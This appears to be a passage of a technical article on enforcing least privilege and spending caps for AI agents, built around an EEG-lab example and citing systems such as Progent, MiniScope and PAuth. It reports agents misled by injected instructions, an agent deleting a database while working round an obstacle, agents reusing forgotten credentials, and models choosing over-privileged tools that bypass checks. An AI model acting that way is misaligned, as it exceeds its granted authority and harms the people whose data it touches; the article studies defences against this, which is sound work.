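A sub-agent's token must not grant access that the agent's own token lacks. Otherwise, an agent that may not change the raw recordings could start a sub-agent that may. The sub-agent's token must also not outlast the agent's. Software outside the agents has to enforce these limits. When the agent requests a token for a sub-agent, the token server compares the requested scopes with those in the agent's own token, one path component at a time, and refuses anything outside them.

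The rule covers only authority passed through tokens, so a sub-agent that runs under the researcher's account on the cluster still has that account's file permissions. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that even agents with strictly limited authorization may pick up forgotten credentials, as the PocketOS agent did.

A delegation token also has to show who gave the authority and who is using it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. The credential they propose contains the agent's identity, its permissions and information about the user, with signatures that make these verifiable. OAuth has a field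 for part of this, called act (for "actor"), which can contain another act field. In the token for batch 7, the relevant lines could read:

```
"sub":   "researcher-12",
"act":   { "sub": "eeg-subagent-07",
           "act": { "sub": "eeg-agent" } },
"scope": "read:/eeg/raw/batch-07 write:/eeg/derived/qc/batch-07"
```

The first line names the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer act field names the sub-agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that started that sub-agent. If someone finds a damaged file, a log that keeps these fields can show which sub-agent wrote it. When every agent runs under the researcher's identity, the log may show only the researcher's name.

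### Standards for agents in 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its *Authorization* (2026, version of 28 July) bases access on OAuth, and its strictest rules concern a token's audience, the service the token is issued for. A client, the part of the agent's software that connects to a tool server, must name that server when it requests a token. The server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass tokens on. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that one deployment can span several services and organisations. Without the audience rule, a token for the EEG storage server could reach another service that also accepts it.

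The rules are looser about scope. They tell clients to request only the scopes they need, and a server that refuses a request should list the missing ones. The client should then ask for a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before, to keep permissions it still needs, so an agent's authority tends to grow during a run. If the EEG agent starts with read access and needs to write once, it will normally keep both permissions afterwards. The protocol's example scopes, files:read and files:write, name an operation but no folder, so whether a token can be as narrow as the SciToken above depends on each server.

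The specification also makes authorization optional, so implementers may leave it out. Under the specification, tools that run on the agent's own machine and exchange text with it directly should take their credentials from the environment instead of following these rules. Many tools on a research cluster are likely to work this way, and their access is only as narrow as the credentials the researcher has put in that environment.

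NIST is still working out its guidance. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, could apply to agents inside organisations. Between February and April, NIST asked for comments on questions such as how to delegate authority and how to revoke an agent's keys. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026, the demonstration project was still at the planning stage. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and NIST was still inviting feedback.

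The August post lists several additions to OAuth that are relevant to the problems above. Rich Authorization Requests describe permissions in more detail than a simple scope does. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a client prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key. It doesn't protect against a misled agent, because the agent has the key. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, carry permissions along a chain of agents and are meant to narrow them at each step.

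These standards can express a narrow permission once somebody has chosen it. Booth and colleagues also ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at the start what an agent will do. The researcher can name the folders for the EEG run in advance. But an agent asked to "find out why these recordings look odd" might reasonably need the amplifier logs, an older archive or a colleague's notes, and nobody could list them all in a token before it began.

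## Who checks each tool call, and against what rules?

A researcher has to choose a token's scope before the agent starts work, but software that checks each tool call can compare the actual request with the task. This software, the enforcement point, runs outside the model, between the request and the code that would carry it out, and either allows or refuses the call.

Many agents run without a check on each tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three common toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the arguments of each call before running it. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), only 9 of 35 developers described controlling which data and tools their agents could access.

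### Five levels of least privilege

Suppose the EEG agent has one tool for reading recordings, one for writing results and one for drafting a new summary table. The lab can apply least privilege at five levels:

| Level | Rule for the EEG agent | What the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | Show only the three tools above | Using a delete tool that the lab's software also offers |
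| Tools it may call now | Allow a draft table only when all 4,000 results exist | Drafting a table from half the archive |
| Arguments | Read only in /eeg/raw, write results only in /eeg/derived/qc | Writing a result over recording 0137 |
| Data returned | Remove names and birth dates from file headers | Sending participants' identities to the model's provider |
| Authority passed to sub-agents | Give the sub-agent for batch 7 only that batch | Overwriting the results of batch 8 |

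Hiding a tool from the model is easy and useful. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that an injected instruction or a single mistake can trigger a dangerous tool just because it is visible to the model. The host must also refuse calls to hidden tools, since a model can output any tool name.

Checking arguments works well when each argument has a narrow meaning, as a file path does, but less well for shell commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which checks the calls of a coding agent with shell access. Its command wrapper recognises programs such as grep, find and ls, but a Python script can open any file without using them. The EEG lab should therefore either leave out the shell or run it under an account that can't write to the raw recordings.

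CapScope also covers the last level in the table. The host sets the maximum authority for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output, and this limit also applies to any sub-agents.

### How Progent decides

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe an enforcement point that applies written rules to tool names and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. In a simplified version of their notation, a policy for the EEG agent might read:

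```
allow   read_recording  when path match "^/eeg/raw/[0-9]{4}\.edf$"
allow   write_result    when path match "^/eeg/derived/qc/[^/]+\.json$"
forbid  write_result    when path match "-reviewed\.json$"
```

The text in quotation marks is a pattern, in which ^ and $ match the start and end of the path. The third rule protects results that a person has already corrected. For each call, Progent checks that tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, and if none does, Progent blocks the call.

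| Call | Rules that match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| write_result on /eeg/derived/qc/0137.json | Allow | Runs |
| write_result on /eeg/derived/qc/0042-reviewed.json | Allow and forbid | Blocked |
| write_result on /eeg/raw/0137.edf | None | Blocked |
| delete_file on /eeg/raw/0137.edf | None | Blocked |

After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user or send the agent an error message. Shi and colleagues used a message that gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish legitimate work, but it could be risky if the agent also has a route that Progent doesn't check. The PocketOS agent did its damage while trying to get round an obstacle.

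An organisation can write generic policies by hand, which apply to every task and override task-specific rules. This is true whether the generic policy allows or forbids an action, so if a lab's generic policy allows all reading, the task's policy can't protect the list of participants' names.

A language model writes the task-specific policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. The model can propose changes to the policy during the run in two steps. It first decides whether the latest call could justify a change, without seeing what the call returned. If so, it sees the result and drafts a new policy.

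That result may contain an injected instruction, so Progent compares the draft with the current policy. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P refuses. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that breaks this rule. If the draft limits the EEG agent to the first 200 recordings, the solver finds none and the change takes effect. If the draft also lets the agent read the amplifier logs, the solver finds such a call and Progent asks for approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even when an injected instruction has misled the model that writes the policy.

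### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the agents' success at their real tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

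In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote the policies and how reliably Progent enforced them. The initial policy without later updates brought attacks down to 2.5%. With manual approval the figure was 0%, but the setup assumed that the reviewer would refuse a malicious recipient, which a tired researcher might not do.

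Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that approvals would be rare, although an open-ended investigation of odd recordings might need more. The main tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent still helped when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, cutting the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If an injected comment causes the EEG agent to mark good recordings as unusable, every resulting call will satisfy the policy.

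### Deriving permissions from the task

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object that handwritten policies require security expertise and that a language model in the enforcement loop can't give a rigorous guarantee. MiniScope instead uses the way OAuth permissions contain one another, as permission to manage a calendar contains permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it then chooses among the remaining options with an integer program, an optimisation over yes-or-no choices. In its simplest form, such a program gives each permission s a cost c_s and a variable x_s, which is 1 if the agent receives the permission and 0 otherwise. It minimises

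Σ c_s x_s

on condition that the chosen permissions cover every call the task needs.

Checking whether one set of permissions contains another doesn't always identify a least set. Suppose the EEG agent could identify the 60 unknown electrode layouts from either the amplifier logs or a technician's notes. Either source would be enough and neither contains the other, so the choice depends on the penalty somebody has assigned to each. If the notes mention participants by name, the lab should give them a higher penalty.

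*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system designed for more precise permissions. An OAuth scope can permit bank transfers, but it doesn't normally specify the amount or the recipient. In PAuth, each server receives the user's request and uses its own language model to translate it into the exact call it should receive. For "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", the call to Chase should be a single transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance. If Citi reports $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101. Citi signs the balance together with a record of where it came from, so the agent can't invent a different figure.

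In some labs, this could block false entries that a folder permission would allow. If the researcher asks for a fixed detector to decide which recordings are usable, the storage server could require the detector's signed result and reject an entry of "usable" when the detector had returned "unusable". In the EEG example, however, the agent judges the recordings itself, so the server has no independent value to check the entry against.

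In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. The team created those calls by changing arguments, substituting tools or skipping conditions, so they weren't a random sample of real attacks. Even if they had been, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Sharma and colleagues also assume that each request is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. "Pay a quarter of my balance" is far less ambiguous than "find out why these recordings look odd".

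Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) present *AgenTRIM*, which audits the available tools before the agent runs, then limits the agent at each step to the tools it needs. They also treat too few permissions as a fault, because an agent that lacks a tool may fail at its task.

### Who says what the task needs?

The four systems share a weak point:

| System | How it determines the need | What could go wrong in the EEG run |
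|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model reads the request and later results | It allows writing anywhere in /eeg/derived |
| MiniScope | An optimiser chooses the cheapest sufficient permissions | The lab has set the cost of reading participants' notes too low |
| PAuth | A language model at each server translates the request | The request doesn't define "usable" |
| AgenTRIM | An audit and a selection at each step | The selection leaves out a tool for reading old file formats |

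Software can apply a rule without error even when the rule is wrong. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a mistake in a policy can either open a vulnerability or break legitimate work. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses access but can miss an access that it should have refused.

Setting permissions once for all users doesn't help much. *SkillScope* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. It classifies 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (9.6%) as able to take actions beyond what the user's task requires. Its classifications aren't perfect (its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is 94.5%), but the number is large enough to show that skill authors often request too many permissions.

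CapScope sets its ceiling, and Progent its first policy, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This improves security, but the agent may not learn which permissions it needs until it reads the data. The EEG lab could write a few generic rules itself, such as a ban on changing raw files, and let a model choose permissions within them. The model's mistakes could then waste time or damage derived results, but they couldn't destroy a recording.

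### Do agents choose the least powerful tool that works?

Even a good policy may leave the agent a choice between a narrow tool and a broad one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For instance, the agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or skip the system's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool can fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

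Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and varied what the agents were told. One version of the prompt told them to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. Another added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agent chose an over-privileged tool. The last column shows how often the agent finished without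 using a powerful tool, first with no help and then with both the instruction and the labels.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 → 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 → 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
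| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

The middle columns make the agents' behaviour look better than it was, because the benchmark stops counting over-privileged choices once an agent has tried each ordinary tool, even though every ordinary tool works on a second attempt. With labels alone, DeepSeek's over-privileged choices fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, but the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%, so the labels mostly postponed its use of powerful tools. Adding the instruction worked better, probably because it told the agents to retry.

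A label giving each tool's typical response time didn't measurably lower the rate on any model, so the other labels did more than add text. But the rates depend on the setup. Yang and colleagues report 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.9% in the replication, where the model often called tools that didn't exist. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. This was safe, but Claude completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without help.

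Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer low-privilege tools when those were sufficient. They report that this substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools and largely preserved general ability. They also report that ordinary safety training didn't reliably carry over to tool choice.

In the EEG run, a brief fault in the cluster's file system could have the same effect as the benchmark's temporary errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures, and its over-privileged rate with failures was 56.6%. The lab could have the host retry temporary errors itself, so that the agent sees fewer of them. It should also remove any powerful tool that the task never needs, because Kimi still used a powerful tool in 57.0% of scenarios with the best combination of prompts and labels. Prompts, labels and training are still worth using for the remaining tools,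 since no rule can settle every choice in advance.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes combining visible costs with limits that the agent can't override. The agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can temporarily borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. It draws on a budget for as long as it holds the extra authority. A separate ceiling prohibits certain operations and combinations, however much of the budget is left.

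The issuer, the software that grants the authority, calculates the cost per minute as

s × Σ (h × w).

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. When the agent has one of these three, s is 1.5, and when it has two, s is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

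The EEG agent already holds sensitive data, so s is 1.5. If it borrows permission to write to the lab's summary table, which isn't an outside channel, it uses 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 units a minute. Holding the permission for six minutes uses 27 units. The proposal's example settings allow up to 20 minutes for writing, which would use 90. The agent can see these figures in advance and return the permission early.

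The budget limits how much authority the agent can hold and for how long, but not how much harm it can do in that time. At 100 MB per second, a thief could copy an EEG recording in five seconds. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore recommend that owners prohibit irreversible misuse outright or require approval each time. They illustrate their proposal with a simulated example but report no experiment on real agents. The labelling study tested one part of the proposal, showing agents the costs without enforcing a budget. Neither study tested whether an enforced budget makes agents more careful or merely stops them when the budget runs out.

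### When permitted calls add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the lab lets the EEG agent read recordings and publish quality reports on a public website. A recording's header contains a participant's name, and the agent copies it into a report. Both actions are allowed, and a rule that checks only the report's destination would miss the leak because the destination doesn't show where the text came from.

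The elastic scheme could prevent this if the agent had also read untrusted input, because the issuer records that the session has held sensitive data and would refuse the outside channel. The lab could also prohibit combining sensitive data with publication. But suppose the lab splits the work between two agents. One reads the recordings and writes notes to a shared folder, and the other, which has never opened a recording, reads that folder and publishes reports. If the notes contain the participant's name and the lab has labelled them harmless, the name can still reach the website without either agent breaking a rule.

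*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to find such arrangements before anything runs. The method links two agents when one can write something the other can read, or when they can communicate directly, provided the potential impact exceeds a threshold the organisation has set. It can then trace which permissions might combine along a chain of agents. A link means only that one agent could influence another. On a research cluster, where many agents may share folders, a low threshold could produce more warnings than anyone would read.

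Other systems track information as it moves and restrict where data from a given source may go. Shi and colleagues mention two, CaMeL and FIDES, but note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and FIDES requires data sources to be labeled in advance. A lab can label a folder of recordings fairly easily, but deciding whether an agent's summary still contains something sensitive is harder.

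Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. In the EEG archive, marking one recording as unusable may be correct, while marking 2,000 could ruin the study. An enforcement point can detect the difference only if it keeps a running total across calls, and someone has to decide what total is too high.

### How to score a policy

Refusing every call blocks every attack, so a policy's score must also count the legitimate work it prevents. Suppose an EEG run makes 12,000 legitimate calls and 10 harmful ones. The table compares two invented policies, assuming a person spends one minute on each refusal.

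| | Fixed rules | A model judges each call |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls blocked | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Legitimate calls refused | 12 (0.1%) | 240 (2%) |
| Time per check | 5 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Total delay from checks | 1 minute | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Staff time spent on refusals | 21 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Under the second policy, 96% of refusals are false alarms, which gives the researcher a reason to start approving blocked calls without reading them. Blocking the extra call is probably worth the time if it would have overwritten a recording that has no copy. If it would have spoiled one derived file, rerunning the analysis would take less time.

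The lab should count completed tasks as well as calls, because an agent can recover from some refusals but not others. It should also measure authority that the agent held and never used. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest multiplying the amount of extra authority an agent holds by how long it holds it. An EEG agent that kept write access to the summary table for 72 hours and used it properly for ten minutes would pass every test of individual calls, but if misled, it could have changed the table at any time in the other 71 hours and 50 minutes.

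## How do limits on steps, time, money and data volume contain a run?

An agent can pass every permission check and still use far more resources than its task is worth. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a secondhand report of two research agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until their team received a bill for $47,000. At a steady rate that is about $4,300 a day, so a $500 cap would have stopped them within three hours. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The most serious cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for such failures, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are.

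### What each cap bounds

A budget for an agent needs several caps, because an agent can waste one resource while barely touching another. Ye and Tan write the condition as

c_i ≤ b_i for every resource i,

where c_i is the amount used so far and b_i is the cap. The run ends as soon as any one resource runs out.

Suppose the lab splits the 4,000 EEG recordings into 125 batches of 32 and gives each batch its own run. At three tool calls per recording, a batch needs 96 calls. An illustrative budget for one batch could be:

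| Resource | Cap | What the cap prevents | What still fits under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 120 | Endless retries | One permitted deletion |
| Tokens (pieces of text the model processes) | 3 million | A conversation that grows without end | A wrong verdict on a recording |
| Elapsed time | 6 hours | A run that hangs all weekend | A deletion that takes nine seconds |
| Model fees and computing | $7 | A large bill | Damage that costs nothing to do |
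| Data read | 20 GB | A second pass through the 16 GB batch | Opening the list of participants' names |
| Data written | 50 MB | Filling the disk | Changing a few bytes in a file header |
| Data sent | 20 MB | Uploading a 500 MB recording | Sending the list of names, at about 200 KB |

A budget can't replace permissions. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a single command, which any budget large enough for useful work would allow. A budget also doesn't count how often the agent analyses the same data, so that needs its own limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and computer systems, lists execution budgets alongside permitted tools, independent checks and rollback duties for each level of autonomy.

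The caps can't stand in for one another either. At each step, the host usually sends the model the whole conversation again, including all earlier tool results. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as

N × P + (N(N − 1)/2) × T,

where P is the length of the starting prompt and T the length of each tool result. If P is 5,000 tokens and T is 300, then 110 calls use about 2.3 million tokens and 220 calls use about 8.3 million. Doubling the calls multiplies the tokens by 3.5. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input still dominated the cost of coding agents with this discount. When Khan used limits on steps to hold spending below about half a cent, the worst overshoot was 1,395% of the cap.

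Data volume is harder to count than calls because one call can start a script that reads the entire archive. The storage server should therefore count the data read and written, and a network gateway should count the data sent.

### Reserving before a call and settling afterwards

Software that checks spending only after each call can't detect an overrun until the money is spent. Khan tested five common set-ups on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a spending cap of two cents. Three limited steps, and two added up the cost after each call. All five overspent in all 30 trials. Khan's own program never did, because it set aside the highest possible cost before each call. The trials were nearly identical, so 30 provide little more evidence than one, but Khan's program also never overspent in another 160 runs, which were more varied.

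The method works like a hotel's hold on a guest's credit card:

```
before the call, under a lock:
    if maximum > available: refuse the call
    available = available - maximum
    reserved  = reserved + maximum

after the call, under a lock:
    reserved  = reserved - maximum
    available = available + (maximum - actual)
    spent     = spent + actual
```

The lock makes other calls wait until the update is complete. The available, reserved and spent amounts always add up to the original budget. If a call needs several resources, the host has to reserve all of them together or refuse the call.

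Suppose $5 remains and the agent starts two calls at once, each costing $4:

| Event | Simple balance check | Reserve and settle |
|---|---|---|
| First call requests $4 | $5 available, so allowed | Allowed, leaving $1 available |
| Second call requests $4 before the first ends | Still $5 available, so allowed | Refused |
| All calls have ended | $8 spent, $3 too much | $4 spent, $1 left |

The maximum cost of a model call is the input length times the input price, plus the maximum permitted output length times the output price. If the input costs $0.06 and the longest possible answer costs another $0.06, the host reserves $0.12. If a short answer brings the actual cost to only $0.07, the host returns the remaining $0.05.

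The estimate has to be cautious, which ties up money. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the ratio close to 1 but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The method can fail on models that reason at length before answering, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. The host also has to trust the usage the provider reports.

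If the host can't put an upper limit on a call's usage in advance, it can only stop the next call. In a test by Ye and Tan, one agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A lab in this position should set the cap below the most it can accept, by at least the amount it expects the largest call to use. If four calls can run at once, the margin has to cover all four.

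### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Several sub-agents can safely hold copies of the same permission to read a folder, but they can't all spend the same last dollar. For every resource, their budgets must add up to no more than the parent's:

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n ≤ B.

Ye and Tan recommend holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs. If the EEG lab has $1,000 for the archive and holds back $125 in a common pool, each of the 125 batches gets $7. Unspent money returns to the pool. If the first 100 batches cost $5 each, the unspent $200 raises the pool to $325, enough to give each of the remaining 25 batches another $13.

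The lab can divide the money among sub-agents in advance, as here, or let them all draw on one account with a lock. Khan compared the two arrangements using three sub-agents that each made one call. Each call cost 23 units, and the host reserved 31 units for it. A unit is a thousandth of a cent.

| Arrangement | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
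| Shared account, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three separate budgets of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three separate budgets of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Only the account without a lock overspent, and it did so in all 30 trials. Khan built the test to produce this error, so it shows how the error can happen but not how often it does. The safeguards also held back work that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but the host could not reserve 31 units for each. Dividing the 60 units in advance left every sub-agent with too little to start.

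Dividing the budget in advance lets sub-agents keep working when they lose contact with the common account. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that if two disconnected agents may both spend the same unallocated dollar, nothing can guarantee that only one will. They also describe a mistake that arises when branches of the work join again. If two sub-agents hand their results to a third that writes the summary, and both pass on a reference to the same $5, the mistake is to count this as $10 when the third agent has only $5 to spend.

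### Jobs that outlive the agent

A budget divided correctly among workers can still be overspent when a message gets lost. In an example by Zhu and Wang, a user authorises two payments, and a coordinator assigns one to worker A and one to worker B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but receives no reply, so its controller treats A as failed and refunds the payment to the coordinator, which lets B spend it. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments from a budget of two.

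The error was to treat the lack of a response as proof that nothing had happened. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the reserved amount stays charged until a trustworthy record shows that the payment either succeeded or never took place. If nobody can find out, the amount is written off. The budget can therefore lose money that was never spent, but an agent can't pay for the same thing twice. Zhu and Wang support the rule with proofs, automated checks of a model of the system and small crash tests. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the gateway that enforces the rule.

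Cluster jobs raise the same problem because they keep running after the agent has stopped. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that designed image-recognition models on a shared cluster for about ten weeks. The agent ended its turn after submitting each job, and an outside signal woke it when the job finished. It submitted around 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 hours of GPU time. The longest ran for six days, during which a cap on the agent's steps or tokens would have had nothing to count.

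For the EEG archive, the program that submits jobs could reserve computing time for each one. A job that requests 16 processor cores for up to three hours reserves 48 core-hours, and if it finishes in two hours, 16 core-hours go back to the budget. The scheduler must end the job after three hours, because otherwise the job could use more than it reserved.

If the agent crashes after submitting the job, its replacement may find no results and submit the same job again. The lab would pay for up to 96 core-hours. To prevent this, the run's budget account has to be kept outside the agent, and the submission program should give each job a fixed name, such as "qc-batch-07". If a second request uses that name, the program returns the existing job instead of starting another.

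### Setting a cap from supervised runs

The researcher can use trial runs to set the cap on calls. Suppose the agent completes 40 trial batches, and 38 of them (95%) need at most 110 calls. A cap of 120 leaves a little room for retries. If the trial runs were typical, this cap would interrupt at most about 5% of the runs that would otherwise succeed, or about six of the 125 batches.

Forty runs is a small sample, though. If two of them needed more than 110 calls, the true share could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), or 21 batches. The researcher should therefore check the first few runs that reach the cap and raise it if the runs were doing useful work. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) based a similar decision on more data. One experiment limited a web-search agent to 50 calls per tool because only 0.8% of the questions needed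 more.

A single supervised run would be a poor basis for setting a cap. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 coding tasks four times. On average, a model's longest attempt at a task, measured in tokens, used about twice as many as its shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The estimate should also leave out failed runs. The models generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved, so including failures would make the cap too high to prevent wasteful runs.

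Asking the agent how many tokens it will need doesn't work well either. The models' predictions of their own token use were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

A cap can still make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise complete. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. Under the tighter limits, average token use was 90% lower and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss. The agents under the tighter limits also received running updates on their budget, so the caps alone may not explain the drop in token use.

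Bai and colleagues' results suggest that many expensive runs gain little from the extra spending. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four attempts to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and in the most expensive attempts the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. A cap set well above the typical cost should therefore stop more unproductive work than useful work, although it will stop any run that reaches it, productive or not.

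### Do agents spend a budget sensibly?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a research question each, six days and $3,000 for model calls. The agents could check their remaining money and time at any moment. One used just over a third of the money. The other used about 40% and declared its work finished hours before the original deadline, shortly after its own reviewing tool had rejected its paper again. The researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers.

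In a repeat of one experiment, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to test one at a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The two models may differ less than these results suggest, because the repeat also changed the program around the agent, which now restarted it whenever it stopped early with budget remaining. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it does show that leftover money doesn't mean the agent did the job well.

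Agents sometimes do better when they can see how much of their budget remains. Liu and colleagues added the number of calls used and remaining to the conversation after every tool result. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult web-search questions.

| Cap on calls to each tool | Budget shown? | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
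| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | Yes | 14.6% | Not given |

When the agent was shown its budget, a cap of 10 searches gave about the same accuracy as a cap of 100 without the display, at 31% lower cost. Without the display, the agent averaged about 14 searches even when it could make 100, often stopping because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. The tests used 2025 models on questions they mostly got wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to quality control on EEG files.

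The form of the message may matter too. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares telling a model how many calls it has left with giving it the price per call, the total budget and the calls so far, from which it has to work out the number left. The host already has that number, so it might as well state it.

### Warnings and a reserve for saving work

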